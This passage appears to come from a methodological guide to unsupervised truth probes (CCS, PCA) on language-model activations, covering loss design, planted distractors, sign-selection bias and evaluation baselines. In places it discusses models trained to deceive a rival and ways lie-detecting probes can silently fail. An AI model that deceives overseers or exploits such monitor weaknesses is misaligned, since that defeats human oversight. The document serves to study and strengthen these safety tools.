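Even an AUROC of 1 isn't proof. Suppose the activation holds the sum of the two halves' truth values and ignores the word between them:

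| Halves | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true | 1 | False | True |
| Both false | 0 | False | False |

The score ranks every true "and" sentence above every false one, and does the same for "or". But "A and B" and "A or B" get the same score when only one half is true, and Burns and colleagues' method for finding the sign depends on that case. Experimenters should therefore test it by checking, on easy labelled statements, that the "or" version scores higher than the "and" version.

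Truth is harder for a probe to detect in more complicated combinations of statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts about cities transferred well to sentences of the form "It is the case both that... and...", but not to sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the longer sentences, but the direction learned from lists of two missed much of it.

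*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* builds a chain of formulas, each of which requires at least k of n conditions to hold and so entails the formula for k − 1. The same pattern would work for "At least three of these five cities are in Germany", but the model would have to count. Population thresholds are a safer choice for the chain because each needs only one fact and a comparison.

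### When "and" and "or" give the answer away

A probe can use the connecting words as a shortcut. If half the statements are true and the experimenter pairs them at random, "and" sentences are true 25% of the time and "or" sentences 75% of the time. A probe that labels every "and" sentence false and every "or" sentence true would be correct on 75% of the compounds.

This probe never breaks the upper limit for "and", because 0 is below any score the two halves could have. It does break the lower limit. If it scores A and B at 1, then "A and B" must score at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but it scores 0. A loss for conjunctions should therefore include both limits:

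[max(0, p(A and B) − min(p(A), p(B)))]² + [max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1 − p(A and B))]²

"Or" needs a matching pair of penalties.

Normalising the "and" sentences separately creates a new problem, although it would seem to remove the shortcut. Suppose a perfect truth probe scores true sentences 1 and false ones −1. Single statements have a mean of 0, so they keep these scores. Conjunctions have a mean of −0.5, so subtracting it moves the true ones to 1.5 and the false ones to −0.5. Every true conjunction then scores above its two true halves, and every false conjunction scores above its false half, so the probe breaks the upper limit every time.

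It is better to write both "A and B" and "A or B" for each pair, add "Yes" and "No" to every sentence, and normalise all the "Yes" texts together and all the "No" texts together. The number of true sentences among the two compounds always equals the number among A and B, so adding the compounds leaves the overall proportion of true sentences unchanged. Any constant effect of the word "and" on the activations appears in both members of a contrast pair, so subtracting one activation from the other removes it.

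### Errors in generated entailments

Language models can write entailments in large numbers, but some that look right are wrong:

| Statement | Seems to entail | Why it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna does not own a red car." | "Anna does not own a car." | Her car may be blue |
| "The ring is made of fake gold." | "The ring is made of gold." | "Fake" cancels "gold" |
| "Ella is a small elephant." | "Ella is a small animal." | "Small" depends on the comparison |
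| "Ben believes that the bank has failed." | "The bank has failed." | Ben may be wrong |

Removing a detail from an affirmative statement usually gives a statement it entails, but negation reverses the direction, which is a common source of mistakes. For example, "Anna does not own a car" entails "Anna does not own a red car".

A faulty entailment penalizes a truth probe only when the first statement is true and the second false, which means many errors do no harm. Longer chains are more likely to contain an error. If 2% of links are wrong, a chain of ten statements (nine links) contains at least one error about 17% of the time. A second model can check each link by looking for a situation in which the first statement is true and the second false.

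An alternative is to use datasets that label whether one sentence entails another, such as those with the premises and hypotheses that Schouten and colleagues used. Their labels often record what a reader would reasonably infer, which is looser than strict entailment. Numerical thresholds avoid this looseness and need no judge, because the entailment follows from the order of the numbers. Dates, prices and distances work in the same way, so researchers can vary the topic without using a model to generate entailments.

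## Testing whether the probe learned truth

A low loss shows that a probe obeys the constraints used in training, but any other feature that those constraints allow would give a low loss too. To find out which feature the probe learned, the experimenter needs some questions with known answers and some non-truth features whose values are under the experimenter's control. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

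1. List the features that the probe might have learned instead of truth, such as a stated opinion, length or political leaning.
2. Plant each feature at random with respect to truth, one feature per copy of the dataset.
3. Score the probe against both the correct answers and the planted feature.
4. Compare it with a random probe, PCA on the contrast pairs and a supervised probe.
5. Train from many random starting points and look at the spread of the results.
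6. Leave one transformation out of training and check whether the probe obeys its truth constraint anyway.

### Planting a feature at random

The experimenter plants a feature by adding it to the text, as with the random words and Alice's opinions in earlier sections. A coin toss decides the feature's value for each question, and both texts in a contrast pair get the same value. For features that are part of a claim's meaning, such as political leaning, the experimenter can instead choose claims so that the feature is unrelated to whether they are correct.

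The coin toss matters because a probe can't distinguish truth from a feature that always accompanies it. If a professor's opinion is right for 90% of the questions, a probe that follows the professor will score 90% on truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case with supervised probes, using models that learned to answer an ally truthfully and to deceive a rival. In the trials with an ally, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer were identical, so a probe trained on one was also trained on the other. At the final layer, a probe trained only on those trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on trials with a rival, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, but a shortage of examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not 0.

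Planting a feature in the training set tests whether the method will learn that feature when it is available, while planting it only in the test set tests whether a trained probe responds to it. The second test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only counts how many of the probe's answers change when each question is written with both values of the feature.

### An example with 400 questions

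Suppose an experimenter trains and tests a probe on yes-no questions that mention a professor's randomly chosen opinion. The test set has 400 questions, and each combination of correct answer and opinion happens to occur 100 times. These are the invented results:

| Correct answer | Professor's answer | Probe answers "yes" | Probe is correct | Probe matches the professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98 | 98 | 98 |
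| Yes | No | 6 | 6 | 94 |
| No | Yes | 94 | 6 | 94 |
| No | No | 2 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | | 200 | 208 (52%) | 384 (96%) |

The probe predicts the professor's opinion 96% of the time, although its accuracy of 52% would by itself suggest that it had learned nothing. Changing the professor's answer from "no" to "yes" raises the share of the probe's "yes" answers by 92 percentage points, while changing the correct answer in the same way raises it by only 4.

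The most informative questions are the 200 on which the professor is wrong. The probe gets 12 of them (6%) right, compared with 98% when the professor is right. A probe unaffected by the professor would be about equally accurate on both halves.

Splitting the questions this way also helps with less extreme results. Suppose another probe scores 75% on truth and 75% on the professor's opinion. In a balanced design like this one, the probe must always be correct when the professor is right, and must match the professor's opinion half the time when the professor is wrong.

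### What choosing the better sign adds

Because of the sign ambiguity, experimenters often try both signs and keep the better one. Canavan and colleagues kept the sign with the higher AUROC, and Farquhar and colleagues generally kept the one with the higher accuracy. This raises the score even of a classifier that guesses at random.

Over n questions, a fair coin gets n/2 right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Keeping the better sign turns every shortfall into an equal surplus. The average gain is therefore the coin's average distance from n/2, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. Dividing by n gives the expected accuracy:

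0.5 + 0.8 × (√n/2)/n = 0.5 + 0.4/√n

| Number of test questions | Expected accuracy of a coin after choosing the sign |
|---|---|
| 25 | 58% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 400 | 52% |
| 1,600 | 51% |

The probe in the example was therefore no better at identifying truth than random guessing would be on average. Choosing the sign on one set of labelled questions and measuring accuracy on another returns the average accuracy of random guessing to 50%.

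Using the test labels to choose among training runs inflates accuracy further. If ten classifiers each answer 400 yes-or-no questions at random and the experimenter keeps the best run and sign, the accuracy is typically nearly 55%. Burns and colleagues avoided this by choosing the run with the lowest loss, which needs no labels.

The probe's sign also affects its score on the planted feature. If the sign were reversed, the probe in the example would score 48% on truth and 4% on the professor's opinion. A score of 4% is as strong evidence of dependence on the opinion as a score of 96%.

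### Comparing the probe with simpler ones

A probe with random weights is a better baseline than a coin flip. The random directions mentioned earlier averaged 63.9% accuracy on five datasets, so a probe that reaches 65% may have learned very little. Comparing the trained probe with PCA on the contrast pairs then shows how much the consistency loss adds to what the paired texts already provide.

A supervised probe shows whether the activations contain the information. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a topic-classification task on T5-11B, every unsupervised method scored close to chance, but a supervised probe could solve it. They suggest that the information was present but not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find. However, they measured the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can often fit even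 random labels, so accuracy on held-out questions gives a more reliable ceiling for the unsupervised methods.

The loss on held-out questions also has a baseline. A probe that gives every text the same score p has a consistency loss of (2p − 1)² and a confidence loss of p². Their sum is smallest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. If a trained probe's loss on held-out questions is above 0.2, it does worse on the CCS loss than a probe that ignores the text.

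The choice of layer can also make a probe look better than it would be in practice. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified mathematics problems, but someone without labels could not choose the layer that way.

### Looking at the spread

CCS can learn different features from different random starting points. In Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

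An average can hide differences between runs. If half the runs score 100% and the other half 50%, the average is 75%, although no run scored near that. It is better to plot every run's accuracy on both truth and the planted feature. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs because they wanted to know how robust the method was.

A narrow spread isn't proof of success, since the CCS runs that tracked Alice's stated opinion varied less than those with random words.

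### Holding out a transformation

If a probe has learned truth, it should obey truth constraints that it never saw in training. For example, an experimenter might train a probe with negation pairs, paraphrases and opposite opinions, then test it on chains of population thresholds. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct answers to run this test.

The consistency test needs a baseline. Only 5 of the 16 ways to label a chain of four thresholds are consistent, so a probe that labels at random will label about 31% of the chains consistently. A probe that labels everything "no" will be consistent on all of them. The experimenter should therefore also check that the labels change from "no" to "yes" at different thresholds for different countries.

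A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned another feature or the model may not have evaluated the new statements. If a supervised probe trained on the same original questions also breaks the constraint, the model or the layer is the more likely cause.

Results for supervised lie detectors give some reason to expect that removing known distractors will help in new situations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds evidence that some earlier probes tracked whether a model was complying with its instructions, or how likely a text was, rather than truth. A new probe, trained on examples that separate truth from these features, had a perfect AUROC on three datasets designed to detect reliance on them. The paper acknowledges that this was expected, because the training data targeted the same features. More encouragingly, the probe also did much better than earlier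 ones on prompts with an "anti-factual" persona.

### How common methods did with salient features

Canavan and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with many methods, including CCS, PCA, random probes, probes trained on easier labelled data, and several ways of prompting the model. Only the supervised methods that served as ceilings could use information about which distracting features the training set contained.

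Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The prompt claimed that the first was more correct than the second, and the method had to judge whether this was true. Canavan and colleagues then planted one feature at a time, on a randomly chosen solution:

| Planted feature | How they added it | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt mentioned a professor who gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
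| Punctuation | They altered it, for example by replacing periods with exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | They rewrote the solution in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most prominent feature. But unlike punctuation, an expert's opinion can be evidence, so some of the drop may come from the model reasonably changing its estimate.

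Two other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR, the set of PolitiFact statements, has labels for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. This remained true for every method except ensembles of principal components when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack information about whether many political claims are correct, which would make the methods more likely to pick up stance. But the ensembles' result suggests that the activations held some of this information.

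Toxicity similarly dominated the answers on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Among the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, only bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly puts the model's own labels into its prompts, avoided this. If many sexually explicit comments are also toxic, this result is harder to interpret than the one for LIAR, because an answer can match both labels. Scoring only the comments on which the two labels differ would avoid this problem.

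### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One was ensembling, which combines many predictors, in this case 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, in the hope that some track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. The consensus rule described earlier adjusts each predictor's sign to agree with the rest, so it can't help if most predictors track the same distractor.

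The other remedy was to add easy labelled data, in this case comparisons of numbers. In one version, a single probe minimized the CCS loss on the unlabelled task and a supervised loss on the comparisons. Another version combined both remedies by using the comparisons to weight the members of an ensemble:

weight ∝ exp[(AUROC on the easy data − 0.5) / 0.1]

Three probes with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 get weights of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The best probe has less influence in a large ensemble. If one probe out of 256 has an AUROC of 0.95 and the rest have 0.5, that probe gets only 26% of the weight.

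Easy data can rule out a distractor only if tracking it causes errors on the easy task. The number comparisons don't mention a professor, so a probe can classify them perfectly and still track the professor's opinion on other data. Adding the professor's random opinions to the easy data as well would penalize such a probe, though Canavan and colleagues did not test this.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the same experiments, that the ensembles of principal components that succeeded on LIAR did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. Rescaling every member of an ensemble to the same variance worsened results on mathematics problems with a professor. On the same problems, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve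 CCS or PCA.

### When CCS and PCA agree

Two methods that give the same answers may seem to confirm each other. Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question, averaging over ten CCS runs. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they should agree on a share of the questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For two methods that are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than the formula predicts.

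They argue that CCS therefore gains little from its consistency loss, since PCA ignores consistency entirely. The claim about PCA is too strong, because PCA on contrast pairs also rewards consistency, as the identity given earlier shows. The confidence loss also makes CCS resemble PCA. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with the confidence loss alone, the probes had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 to the first principal component.

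The two methods thus look for similar things in the same activations, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either has found truth. They would agree if both had learned truth and the same questions were difficult for both, but also if both had learned Alice's opinion. It is more useful to compare them on questions where truth and the planted feature conflict.

CCS is still slightly more accurate than PCA on average. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) suggests this may be because CCS learns a constant as well as weights, whereas PCA always uses a threshold of zero. However, the constant cancels out of CCS's final answer, so it could matter only through its effect on training.

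### Several accurate probes

CCS can also have more than one good solution. Farquhar and colleagues cite Fabien Roger (2023), who constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. Finding one such probe therefore doesn't show that it is the only truth-like feature in the activations.

Probes with different weights can still detect the same feature. Suppose three numbers in the activation are each 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that uses any one of these numbers can be right about 98% of the time. Three probes that each use a different number have directions at right angles to one another, yet any two of them give the same label to about 96% of the texts, because all three numbers are noisy measurements of one feature.

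Two probes can also give similar answers for different reasons. If a professor is right 90% of the time, a perfect truth probe and a probe that follows the professor will agree on 90% of the questions. That is only slightly less agreement than between the noisy probes, but these two will always disagree on the 10% that the professor gets wrong.

It is better to compare probes by their answers than by the angles between their directions, and to include questions on which the suspected features conflict. If several accurate probes agree on those questions, the choice of probe matters less. If they disagree, even a few labelled questions of this kind can help the experimenter choose between them.

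### Failures that no planted test reveals

Passing a planted test shows only that a probe resists the planted feature. In Canavan and colleagues' results, planting punctuation and tense changed accuracy only slightly, but nearly all the methods followed political leaning on LIAR. Someone who had planted only punctuation and tense might have concluded that most of the methods were robust.

Other distractors were already in the data. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS on T5-11B was about 60% accurate on most topics but much more accurate on texts about companies. This happened even with the ordinary prompt, in which Alice answered correctly. They concluded that the probe had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. Canavan and colleagues attributed part of the low accuracy on the computer commands described earlier to features such as length, even though the training set was balanced.

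An experimenter can easily measure how well length, topic, source or author predicts the probe's answers, without knowing the correct answers. A strong relationship shows which feature to plant or balance next, though it isn't always a fault, since the feature may be related to truth.

This check can't find a feature that nobody thought to measure. Canavan and colleagues call the resulting errors silent failures. Their example is an unsupervised method used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. Nobody could label real cases to check the method, so its errors might go unnoticed until they caused serious harm.

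More labels of the usual kind would not solve this. A probe that tracks common beliefs, as in the Great Wall example, would score perfectly on any number of questions that most people answer correctly. Planted words and opinions may also have no effect on it.

Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluation datasets that contain the main difficulties of the intended use. To test whether a probe tracks common beliefs, an experimenter could use questions that specialists can answer but most other people get wrong, and score the probe against both the specialists' answers and the popular ones, treating popular belief like a planted feature. A probe that matches the specialists' answers has passed a harder test, but it might still be tracking what specialists believe rather than what is true. On questions that no specialist can answer, there are no labels to distinguish the two.
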